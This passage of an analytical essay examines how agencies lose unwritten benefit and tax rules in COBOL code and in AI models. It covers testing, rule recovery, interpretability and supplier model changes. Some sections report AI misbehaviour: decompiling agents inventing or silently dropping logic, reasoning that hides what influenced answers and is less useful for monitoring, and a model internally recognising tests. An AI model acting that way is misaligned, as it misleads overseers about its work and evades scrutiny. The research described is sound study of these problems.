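If one claim in 10,000 takes a particular path through the code, the chance that none of 10,000 claims takes it is about 37% (0.9999^10,000). With 30,000 claims, the chance falls to about 5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a path, an agency needs about 3/*p* cases, where *p* is the fraction of cases that take it. For a path that one claim in a million takes, that is 3 million claims. New Jersey received about 332,000 initial claims in the eight months before the pandemic, and at that rate it would need six years to receive 3 million.

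Many rare paths in benefit and tax programs are used in clusters rather than independently. A rule for recessions or natural disasters may go unused for millions of claims and then apply to thousands in a month. To test these rules, the number of years a parallel run lasts matters more than the number of claims it processes. If a situation arises on average once in ten years, a one-year run will miss it about 90% of the time, and a three-year run about 73% of the time (0.9³). Some of the 6,000 paths in the IRS's core tax code were this rare. If there were 100 of them, a one-year run would exercise about 10 on average.

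Replaying old cases is usually faster than waiting for new ones. If the agency has kept thirty years of claims, running them all through both programs would have only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing a situation that arises once in ten years. Changes in the law since then don't matter, because the agency is comparing the two programs' results with each other, not with what it paid at the time. Programmers can also record which lines ran during the comparison. For any line that never ran, they can use slicing to find out what would trigger it, then write a test case that does.

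### Rebuilding the French income tax

A French project used most of these methods on a real tax system. The tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates income tax with rules written in M, a programming language it designed in 1990. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko describe how they rebuilt the calculation from outside the agency.

After many public requests, the state had published most of the M rules, which came to about 92,000 lines for the 2018 version. It held back another 35,000 lines in the general-purpose language C, which run the M rules several times with different settings. The DGFiP had started this second program in 1995, when it needed a feature that M could not express and lacked the expertise to extend the language. It kept adding special cases to the program, and did not publish it for fear that someone might exploit its security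 flaws. An outsider therefore had most of the formulas but could not calculate a household's tax from them.

M also treats a blank box on the tax form differently from a zero, which a reader would not expect. Adding 5 to a blank gives 5, but multiplying 5 by a blank, or comparing the two, gives another blank. Programmers wrote "+ 0" throughout the rules to turn blanks into zeros. These additions look pointless to anyone who does not know how M handles blanks.

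The researchers took more than a year to work out how M behaves. At first they treated the system as a black box and used the DGFiP's simplified online tax calculator as a source of correct answers. Once the rules were public, they typed invented households into the calculator by hand and adjusted their version of M until the results agreed. This persuaded the DGFiP to take them seriously. The agency then let them read the source code of its M compiler (the program that translates M into C) at its offices, provided they took nothing away.

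Reading code revealed rules that testing had missed. Merigoux and colleagues studied the C code that the old compiler produced and found how the DGFiP's system rounds amounts. It adds 0.50005 and drops the fraction, whereas ordinary rounding adds 0.5. An amount of €100.49996 therefore becomes €101 instead of €100. The two methods differ only when the fraction is between 0.49995 and 0.5, or for about one amount in 20,000 if fractions are evenly spread. By the formula above, a test of 10,000 random amounts would have a 61% chance of missing the difference.

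The researchers then designed a small language for the logic of the unpublished program and wrote a new compiler, Mlang. The DGFiP's lawyers write test cases by hand every year, and the agency shared some of them. Mlang gave the right result on all 476 that the researchers could use. It also matched the old system on 1,267 more cases, made by randomly altering the lawyers' cases, but these were too similar to the originals to exercise much new code. The researchers then used a fuzzer, a program that searches for inputs that make the code behave in new ways, to generate about 30,000 cases. They reduced these to 275, which covered the code much better than the earlier cases and exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

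Mlang also shows how much code a technique like slicing can remove. The full calculation had 656,020 instructions. When the researchers kept only the income tax as an output, and only marital status and the couple's two salaries as inputs, the compiler reduced it to 553 instructions, which a person could read in a day or two.

This is strong evidence that outsiders can recover a national tax calculation, but they needed the agency's help to finish. The evidence is weaker for tax that the DGFiP adjusts after an audit, because the agency had not shared its tests for those rules. The DGFiP still had its tax rules and updated them every year, but it had lost some of its knowledge of the language they were written in. By 2020 it had officially begun moving to Mlang, and *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the work as still under way.

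### AI explanations of COBOL

AI models can read code much faster than people, so an agency could have every line of an old system explained at modest cost. Measuring the accuracy of those explanations is harder, partly because so little old code has a correct explanation to compare them with. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, reviewed 2,316 blocks of COBOL from 14 open-source projects and kept the 243, about one in ten, for which two reviewers agreed that the original programmer's comment explained the code correctly.

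They then had two models work together, one explaining the code and the other combining its explanations. An AI judge gave the explanations of single blocks an average of 6.01 out of 10, compared with 5.57 for a baseline method. For whole projects, the results were at least as good as 9 of 11 existing descriptions, but describing a project's purpose is much easier than finding a $12 deduction. The researchers also scored explanations by how closely their wording matched the programmers' comments, which is a poor guide for legal rules. "Subtract $12 before the cap" and "subtract $12 after the cap" differ by one word but give some claimants different payments.

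Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, asked about exact details. They used the COBOL that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, publishes for pricing hospital outpatient services. The models had to trace how the code sets a value or computes a price, first by choosing from a list of answers and then without the list:

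| Model | Code supplied (tokens, or word fragments) | Correct with answer options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32,000 | 98.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 512,000 | 94.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32,000 | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 87.1% | 50.0% |

An agency looking for an unknown rule has no list of answers to choose from, so the last column is more relevant. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because another model graded the open answers and a question written for multiple choice can be vague without its options. The models also often gave wrong answers when the researchers added irrelevant code, even though the passage they needed was still there. Old benefit systems contain a lot of code that is irrelevant to any one question.

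*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) is the study closest to an agency's task. Ahmed and Galib wrote eight imitation legacy programs, seven for telecommunications and one for banking, and listed 106 rules in them. Their system found 92.3% of the listed rules on average, and 90.2% of the rules it reported were on the list. Three of the eight rules it missed were inside nested conditions in one program. But it found some rules that the code only implied, such as an exemption that let customers with suspended accounts cancel their service.

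A 92.3% success rate would still leave about 150 rules missing from software with 2,000. The true rate is uncertain because the human list was incomplete. For one program, the list had 12 rules and the system reported 25, and the extra ones were plausible rules that the human had left out. Rules that both the human and the system overlooked do not affect the score. The programs were also only 195 to 310 lines long, while Wisconsin's benefit system has 8.6 million lines.

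When the same system wrote new programs from the rules it had found, the programs passed only about 23% of their tests. In one case, an attempt to fix two rules broke seven others. The 23% figure is weak evidence of what current models can do, since Ahmed and Galib mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and some programs failed completely because of software incompatibilities.

Some rules are hard to find because they are outside the part of the program that does the calculating. COBOL programs declare the size of each field in a separate section. Suppose the invented program declares WEEKLY-BENEFIT as a three-digit number. A worker with $27,300 in her best quarter should get the $500 maximum. The division gives 1,050, but unless the programmer has added a check, COBOL will typically drop the first digit and store 050. Line 200 then raises 50 to the $100 floor, so she gets the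 smallest benefit instead of the largest. An explanation based only on lines 100 to 500 would miss this.

*CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to include such limits in their summaries. On 200 pieces of code from real companies, its 8-billion-parameter model scored about 4% higher on accuracy and 8% higher on completeness than a 235-billion-parameter model that a company was already using. An agency could run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computers, which matters if the law forbids it to send its code elsewhere.

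Models also seem to read COBOL better than they write it, which is encouraging because recovering rules mostly requires reading. The model Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained in *COBOL-Coder* translated up to 84% of short COBOL exercises into correct Java on the first attempt, but only 35% of the Java exercises into correct COBOL.

Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at related work. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on its first attempt in a test of understanding compiled programs without source code, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that has lost its source code is therefore in a much better position than even a year ago. No published study seems to have tested the latest models on a whole government benefits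 system yet.

### Checking an explanation when there is no correct one

An agency that asks AI to explain undocumented code has no correct explanation to compare the result with. In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) suggest using agreement between models as evidence that an explanation is correct. The outsourcing company Infosys has put their method into use. Three models summarize the same piece of COBOL, then another model compares Infosys's summary with each of the other two and scores the agreement out of 10.

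The method averages the two scores, counting any disagreement as zero, and subtracts a penalty only if both comparisons find a disagreement. If each comparison has a 10% chance of reporting a false disagreement and their errors are independent, both will do so only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so a good summary will rarely receive the penalty. A summary with one perfect score and one disagreement gets 5 out of 10, and a person should review it.

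However, models learn from much of the same text and may misread unusual code in the same way. All three could agree on a summary that misses the three-digit limit on the benefit or leaves out line 400. To address this problem, Colombo and colleagues have another model look for code that the summary does not cover. An agency could do part of this check by using an ordinary program to list every IF in the code, then finding the sentence of the summary that accounts for each one.

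As a stricter check, someone who has not seen the old code writes a new program from the explanation alone, and the agency runs both programs on the same cases. If the explanation leaves out employer class 7, the new program will pay $350 where the old one pays $338. This check can find only the errors that the chosen cases trigger, so the arithmetic for rare paths applies here too. People still help check for the rest. *From Black Box to Blueprint* (Palanisamy, 2025) describes using AI to work out what a client's system did from its screens, compiled programs and data, with human validation still central.

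### How hobbyists rebuild video games

The most dramatic recent successes in reading old programs have come from video games. Hobbyists decompile games, recreating source code from the version that runs on the machine, so they can fix bugs, change the games or move them to new devices. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site where they worked together, announced in October that it was closing because AI had "broken" the community side of the work. Its administrator wrote that even a moderately sized game used to take several people years.

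TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the change partly to better AI and tools and partly to the five or six years that volunteers had already spent on many of the games. It also emphasizes that the work is easy to check. In a "matching" decompilation, the hobbyist or AI agent writes source code, compiles it with the original compiler and settings, and compares the result with the original game. If every byte is the same, the code is right. An agent can repeat this for hours without anyone checking its work.

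Matching avoids the problem of rare cases because it compares the instructions themselves. If someone decompiled the invented benefit program and wrote SUBTRACT 13 instead of SUBTRACT 12, the compiled versions would differ even if no class 7 employer had laid anyone off for fifty years.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter without such a check. After a month, four agents had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong in many places, because the agents had invented some logic and removed other logic they judged unnecessary. One agent reviewed the others' work, but it tended to accept the reasons in their comments without checking the original game.

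Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each rebuilt function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* later reported that 83% of the functions in the game, Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, matched byte for byte. A benefits agency could easily make the same mistake as in that first month. Its officials would see a new system that paid most people correctly and had clear comments in its code, so they would have little reason to suspect that some of the rules were invented.

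Exact matching would help a government agency that had lost its source code, although it would not recover the original names. It cannot confirm that an English explanation of the code is right. It also cannot check a move from COBOL to Java, because the compiled programs will differ even if they calculate the same payments. TechSpot says the same approach works wherever someone can compare old and new outputs, including overnight bank jobs. But comparing outputs is a weaker test than comparing bytes, because it covers only the cases that someone runs.

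Running the old program can also be difficult. Dau and colleagues compiled more than 30,000 COBOL programs with a free compiler that needs no mainframe. Cognition (2026), which sells AI coding agents, is therefore too sweeping when it calls running the old program the most critical problem with COBOL, on the grounds that the agents' own computers cannot run programs designed for mainframes. But a benefits system also depends on the mainframe's databases and job schedules, which an agency would have to copy or imitate before an agent could test its work.

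Large AI conversions in government have a poor record so far. Lin and colleagues report that a plan to use AI to convert more than 60 million lines of COBOL at the Social Security Administration within months had failed after nearly a year. They take this as evidence against translating code without first understanding it, but such a large project on such a short schedule could have failed for other reasons.

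### Whether the $12 was law, policy or a mistake

Slicing, testing and AI can all show what line 400 does, but not whether the $12 was law, policy or a mistake. The lawyers' test cases in France come closer to settling that. If the lawyers worked out the expected tax from the statute, a program that fails one of their tests departs from their reading of the law. But someone had to write those tests independently of the program, and the invented agency has no such tests.

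An AI model asked for a reason will usually give one. It might suggest that the $12 recovers the extra cost of seasonal layoffs, since many states have special rules for seasonal work. That would be a reasonable guess, but it would be based on information about other states. If an analyst copied it into the new system's documentation without marking it as a guess, the next reader would take it for the agency's actual reason.

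The code can at least help people narrow their search of other records. If old copies of the program or payment records show that the deduction began in July 1983, the agency can concentrate on outside records from around that date. This search takes much less work with AI, because a model can quickly read decades of whatever laws and memos have survived.

What the agency should do depends on what officials find. If a current law requires the deduction, the agency should keep it and record the citation. If a law required the deduction until the legislature repealed it in 1991, the agency has been underpaying people ever since. If the only authority is a director's memo, lawyers will have to decide whether the director had the power to order the deduction. If the original specification has no deduction, line 400 is probably a programmer's mistake. If officials find nothing, they still have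 to choose between $338 and $350 for the next claimant, and they should record that they chose without knowing why the deduction was there.

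## Where the rules sit when an AI model decides cases

If the invented agency replaced its old program with an AI model, it might still pay the class 7 claimant $338 but no longer have a line 400. That depends on whether the agency has the model write an ordinary program or handle each claim itself. A model that handles claims works from its **weights**, the learned numbers inside it, and its **prompt**, the written instructions and material it receives with each case. Staff can read the prompt. They can also print the weights if the supplier gives them a copy, but they could not work out from billions of numbers what a claimant will get.

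| How the agency uses AI | Where the operative rule is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes a program, and the program decides | In the code | Anyone who knows the programming language |
| A model applies a manual in its prompt | Partly in the manual, partly in the weights | Anyone can read the manual, but not what the weights add |
| The agency trains a model on past decisions | In the weights | Nobody directly, though analysts can test the model |
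| A model draws on accumulated corrections and memory | In the notes, the software that selects them, and the weights | Staff can read each note, but not the combined effect |

### Code that an AI model writes

If the agency gives a model the benefit statute and asks for a program, the program should pay the class 7 claimant $350, because the statute contains no deduction. If the agency instead gives the model the old COBOL and asks for a Java translation, the new program should pay $338. Either way, a programmer can read the new program, and it will keep paying the same amounts even if the supplier withdraws the model.

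The agency could still lose the rule as Colorado did, by putting code into use before anyone has checked it against the law. AI adds to that risk because a model can write code much faster than staff can review it. But the rule the agency actually applies is in a file, so the usual methods of recovering rules from code will work on it.

### A manual in the prompt

The agency could also write its rules in an English manual and send it to the model with the facts of each claim. The class 7 claimant should get $350 if the manual gives only the statutory formula, or $338 if staff have copied the deduction into it. A claimant's lawyer could read this manual without knowing any programming language, which is an advantage over COBOL.

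However, the manual contains only part of the rule the model applies. Suppose one page has an instruction to subtract $12 for employers in class 7, and another, ten pages later, sets a minimum benefit of $100. The old program pays $88 to a class 7 claimant with $2,600 in her best quarter. A model would probably apply the minimum last and pay $100, as most human readers would. Because the manual does not specify which step comes first, the result depends on the model's weights.

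The model's weights matter more where the law calls for judgment. A manual might require a "good faith effort" to find work and suggest three applications a week. Suppose a claimant sends two and spends a day at a training course. If the model accepts nine out of ten such claims, the agency is applying a standard that nobody wrote. Human clerks also develop unwritten standards, but these vary from clerk to clerk, and a claimant who gets a strict clerk may get a lenient one on review. A single model would apply the same standard to every claim in the state.

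A model can also give different answers to the same claim, because it usually generates text partly at random. The agency can reduce this variation by changing the model's settings and leaving the arithmetic to an ordinary program. The variation is harder to remove from judgments such as whether somebody made a good faith effort.

### Training on past decisions

An agency with decades of records might train a model to decide new claims the way its staff and software decided old ones. During training, a program gives the model a past claim, compares the model's answer with the amount the agency paid, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring its answer closer to that amount. The program repeats this for hundreds of thousands of claims.

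If the records include the employer's class, the model will probably learn that claimants in class 7 get $12 less. The agency could then delete the old COBOL, including line 400, and the model would still pay $338 to the claimant with $9,100, although no text or line of code would contain the deduction.

Leaving the employer's class out of the records might only spread the deduction around. Suppose the model sees each claimant's county instead, and half the claimants with these wages in one coastal county worked for class 7 canneries. Models that predict amounts often learn by minimizing the squared error, and the answer that does this best is the average of what similar claimants received:

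0.5 × $338 + 0.5 × $350 = $344

If a fraction *q* of similar claimants had the deduction, the model would pay $350 − $12*q*. If half of them had it, the model would pay $344, so cannery workers in that county and neighbors who had never worked in a cannery would all get $6 too little. Neither the law nor the old program contains a rule that sets the payment at $344.

Unusual cases are even less predictable. If no class 7 claimant in the records ever reached the cap, the training data doesn't show whether such a person should get $488 or $500, but the model will still produce an amount. And if the legislature changes or repeals one of these rules, the agency has to correct the old records and retrain the model, or add a separate program that changes the model's answer afterward, because there is no line of code for a programmer to delete.

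### Corrections and memory

Some AI systems keep notes from one case to the next. Suppose the agency starts with a manual that sets everyone's benefit at $350. A supervisor who remembers the old system changes three cannery workers' benefits to $338, and the AI system saves a note that cannery claims may need a lower benefit. A year later it has 5,000 notes. For each new claim, a search program picks the ten that look most relevant and adds them to the prompt.

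A cannery worker might now get $338 if the search finds the note and $350 if it does not. The result could depend on whether her employer wrote "cannery" or "seafood processing" on a form. Staff can open any of the 5,000 notes, but to know which rule decided her claim, they also need to know which ten the search returned and how the model weighed them against the manual. Colorado's 5,943 pages of workarounds had a similar effect, although a clerk there at least chose which one to follow.

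The agency or its supplier may also use the corrections to adjust the model's weights. Deleting the note will then not remove the deduction, because the model has learned it.

### Asking the model for its reasons

An agency can ask a model why it paid $338, and can also save the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Either explanation is useful only if it describes what produced the answer.

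Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning typically included an argument for the answer but left out the hint.

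These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to read in this way. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings concern efforts to catch unwanted behavior, and nobody seems to have repeated them with benefit claims. But a current model can easily divide $9,100 by 26 and subtract $12, so it could do the whole calculation without writing any of it down.

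Stated reasons are still worth having, because a claimant can check them against the law. If the stated reason is a deduction that the legislature has repealed, she can win her appeal whether or not that deduction produced the answer. The greater danger is a lawful reason attached to an answer that the model reached some other way. A model trained on old decisions might pay $338 with the explanation that it had applied the statutory formula, and an official who didn't do the division would have no reason to object.

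### Fitting simple rules to a model's decisions

Analysts can study the model's decisions instead of its explanations. They collect, say, 100,000 decisions and look for a short set of rules that gives the same results. They usually measure success by fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model agree.

A formula with high fidelity to the model can still miss a rule. Suppose 2% of claimants are in class 7, and the model has learned the deduction perfectly. An analyst who proposes the plain statutory formula, with its floor and cap, will match the model in at least 98% of cases but miss the rule the agency was looking for. To find it, the analyst needs to list the 2,000 or so mismatches and see what they have in common. Here nearly all of them would be class 7 claimants who got $12 less than the formula gives, so the deduction would be easy to spot.

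This works well for arithmetic and less well for judgment. A model's decisions about good faith may depend on dozens of details in a claimant's letter. A short set of rules would then miss many cases, and a set that closely matched the model's decisions might run to hundreds of pages.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that agencies and companies should make high-stakes decisions with models people can read, rather than use unreadable models and explain them afterward. Once the invented agency had found the formula and the deduction, it could follow her advice by turning off the model and running the rules. It would lose nothing on benefit amounts. But a readable rule for good faith might decide some claims less accurately than the model does, and the agency would then have to choose between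 accuracy and being able to say what its rule is.

### Testing with paired cases

Comparing two invented claimants who differ only in employer class would reveal the $12 deduction in a model, as it did in the COBOL program. Such tests are often easier to run on a model because nobody has to copy a mainframe first. The tester can also vary words as well as numbers, for example by changing "cannery" to "bakery" in a thousand letters and comparing the payments.

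The Dutch city of Rotterdam trained software on past investigations to score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 inputs and combined hundreds of decision trees. A person could follow any one tree, but nobody could work out the total score by reading them all. By changing one characteristic at a time, the reporters found that the score tended to rise for women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch. City officials, who had stopped using the model in 2021, had the same file and could have run the same tests.

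Small differences in judgment take many more tests to detect than a fixed deduction does. If a model accepts 70% of good faith claims from bakery workers and 65% from otherwise similar cannery workers, a tester needs about 1,400 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. Matched pairs reduce that number. Someone also has to think of comparing canneries with bakeries, and a letter can vary in far more ways than a COBOL record with a dozen fields.

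A model may also treat a test differently from a real claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the internal states of Claude Opus 4.6, studied before its release, represented the situation as a test although its output did not mention this. An invented claimant with round wages and a bland letter might look like a test. Testers can reduce the problem by copying real claims and changing one fact.

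### Reading the weights

**Interpretability** researchers try to explain a model's behavior from what happens inside it. Much of their work concerns neurons, small units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every word fragment the model processes. Each neuron shifts the model's calculation in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the size of its activation. If researchers knew what each neuron responds to and contributes, they might be able to trace a payment of $338 to its cause.

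For years, interpreting individual neurons looked hopeless because each seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. In 2023 an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". Goodfire also has a commercial interest in models being readable.

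Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, found something similar with a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a small Llama model contributes the same word, "John", for two very different subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

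Knowing what individual neurons do is not enough to know a rule. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally concern related concepts. If the $12 deduction is also spread across many neurons, an auditor might find neurons for canneries, employers and reduced payments and still not know whether the deduction comes before or after the cap.

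Larger models are harder to trace. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports Cammarata's picture. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needs is about twenty times as high. An auditor tracing one decision has to account for all the needed neurons, for every word fragment in the claim.

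For an agency that trains its own model, the most promising method is to compare the trained model with the version it started from. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons before and after extra training in models with planted behaviors, which helped an auditor find what the training had added. If the invented agency had trained an open model on its old decisions, the neurons that changed most might lead an auditor to the canneries even if no one had suspected them. But the planted behaviors were probably more conspicuous than a $12 deduction. The method also requires the weights, which suppliers of the leading commercial models do not hand over.

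The same study gives reason to doubt that an agency could reliably remove a rule. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. A deduction differs from that kind of knowledge, but an agency that trained its model to stop subtracting the $12 could not be sure that the rule was gone. The model might still apply it to claims that looked unlike those used in the retraining.

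Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get readable text out of a model directly. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the rebuilt state less accurate, so training favors more informative descriptions. AI agents with this tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be true, and the researchers used other methods to confirm their main findings. An agency defending a payment in court would also need to confirm the descriptions by other methods.

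Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, toward detecting and explaining particular instances of unwanted behavior. That approach is better suited to investigating one strange payment than to writing down every rule a model applies. No one appears to have recovered a complete set of benefit rules from a language model's weights.

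### When the supplier changes the model

Most agencies will rent a model rather than build one, and suppliers often replace their models. A replacement does not affect a program that an AI model has already written. But where the model itself decides cases, a new version can change the rule being applied even if the agency has not edited any of its instructions.

If the manual is in the prompt, its text stays the same, but the new model may interpret it differently. It might apply the $100 minimum before the deduction and start paying $88. If the agency trained the old model on past decisions, it will have to train the new one too, and the two may agree on ordinary claims but differ on rare ones. Some of the accumulated notes will correct mistakes that only the old model made. A note to be more generous about training courses could make the new model too lenient if it is already generous.

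*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is the best-known measurement of such a shift. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the June version was also less willing to answer opinion questions. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so these figures are a poor guide to how large a shift to expect today, but they show that a model sold under one name can answer the same question differently three months later. Comparable measurements for benefit decisions do not seem to exist.

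Even a clearly better version of a model can change many decisions. Suppose the old version gets 4% of eligibility decisions wrong and the new one gets 3% wrong. If the old version also makes every error the new one makes, the two disagree on 1% of claims. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 7%. In a state with 100,000 claims a year, the new version could reverse between 1,000 and 7,000 outcomes, and it could wrongly decide up to 3,000 claims that the old version would have decided correctly.

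The agency can find these people by running both versions on the same claims, as the IRS did with its old and new tax engines. It has to do this before the supplier turns off the old version, whereas an agency that still ran COBOL could choose when to stop. Once the old model is off, the only record of its rules is its past decisions, unless someone has kept a copy of the weights.

### What agencies use AI for now

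A model decides a case if its output takes effect unless somebody steps in, and assists if nothing happens until a person acts. Michigan's MiDAS decided fraud cases by this test, because staff could intervene but did not have to. However, it was ordinary software that used logic trees, not a learned model. In most of the AI uses that agencies have described publicly, the model assists.

The IRS, the best-documented example, had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from reporting. The uses GAO describes include chatbots, voicebots that answer taxpayers' calls, and tools that help select returns for audit. In October 2026 Heckman reported that the agency's chief was pushing for an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of its workforce.

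One new IRS tool comes close to the line between assisting with decisions and making them. In November an IRS official said the agency was piloting an AI agent to help staff with "rote" tasks after a return has been flagged for possible fraud (Bracken, 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*). According to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), older machine-learning models flag unusual returns, the agency compares those returns with other data, and the new agent would then assemble the case for a person to decide. That person will mostly see what the agent includes. If the agent tends to leave out letters in which taxpayers explain themselves, that omission becomes part of how the IRS decides fraud cases without appearing in any policy.

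Choosing whom to investigate also has consequences, even if a person makes the final decision. A taxpayer selected for audit by a model has to find receipts and answer questions. Don't Mess With Taxes describes a TIGTA report which found that the IRS's selection models led to many audits that changed nothing, and which proposed using the results of past audits to improve the models. That would probably waste less of everyone's time, but the models would also learn from auditors' past decisions, including any habits the auditors had.

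The IRS's records of its AI systems are patchy. In a September 2026 report, TIGTA looked at how the agency had checked the data for five uses of AI. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of the five had documents describing the testing. Managers said they had done the checks, but TIGTA concluded that they had not made documenting them a priority. Five cases are too few to give a rate for the whole agency, and missing paperwork does not show that the models were wrong. New Jersey's auditors found a similar gap in the records of changes to LOOPS.

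The report also found that the IRS needed to better manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, the federal term for systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The IRS agreed with the recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026. The agency's AI inventory may not list all of these systems, because GAO had found that it omitted several AI tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases.

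Benefits agencies that let a language model decide who is eligible are harder to find. The closest case may be Nevada. Feathers (2024) reported in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that the state planned to have a Google model read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review before issuing it. Officially the referee decides, but human review did little to stop wrong decisions in the benefit systems that Citron studied. If Nevada's referees accept nearly every draft, the state will in practice be applying the model's unwritten standard for matters such as what counts as good cause to quit a job.

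## Do the software cases predict the same for AI models?

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum worried about lost rules when many of today's legacy systems were still new. His *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) described huge government and military programs that teams had pieced together over years, and whose programmers had mostly moved on by the time anyone used them. He thought that, as a result, officials were making decisions by rules that "no one knows explicitly", and that the rules were becoming "immune to change" because any substantial modification would probably break the system.

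He was more right about the first than the second. Colorado did apply hundreds of rules that its officials did not know about. But New Jersey made 120 changes to an old COBOL system in eight months of 2020, and the IRS replaced the core of its master file in 2025. An argument that AI models will repeat this history has to fit both kinds of case. It runs as follows:

1. Agencies lost rules because the operative rule existed in only one place, the running system, and nobody recorded the changes to it.
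2. A model that decides cases can become such a place.
3. Rules are harder to read from a model than from code.
4. The loss stays hidden until the rules must change quickly.

If all four premises hold, an agency that relies on a model could discover in a crisis that it cannot state, amend or take back its own policy.

### Kulveit and Coglianese

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument. The most far-reaching related one is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI could end this need. The paper notes that people can question a human official, whereas an AI system's decisions "might be too complex for meaningful human review". It adds that citizens may no longer understand the law if AI systems draft and interpret it.

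*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. An agency can lose track of its rules without it, as Colorado did with decision tables. But Kulveit and colleagues reason mainly from incentives, and the benefit and tax cases bear on only a small part of what they claim.

The law professor Cary Coglianese has defended government use of machine learning for almost a decade. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) concludes that American law does not stop agencies from using models that are hard to explain. It argues that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining a model's purpose, design and basic functioning. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) adds that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability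 better than the present system does.

Even if Coglianese is right about the law, agencies could still lose track of their rules. Suppose the invented agency trains a model on its old decisions and tells a court that the model predicts what the agency would have paid, with 99% accuracy on claims not used in training. That explanation covers the model's purpose, design and basic functioning. But a cannery worker could not learn from it that she is losing $12 a week, and possibly nobody at the agency knows either.

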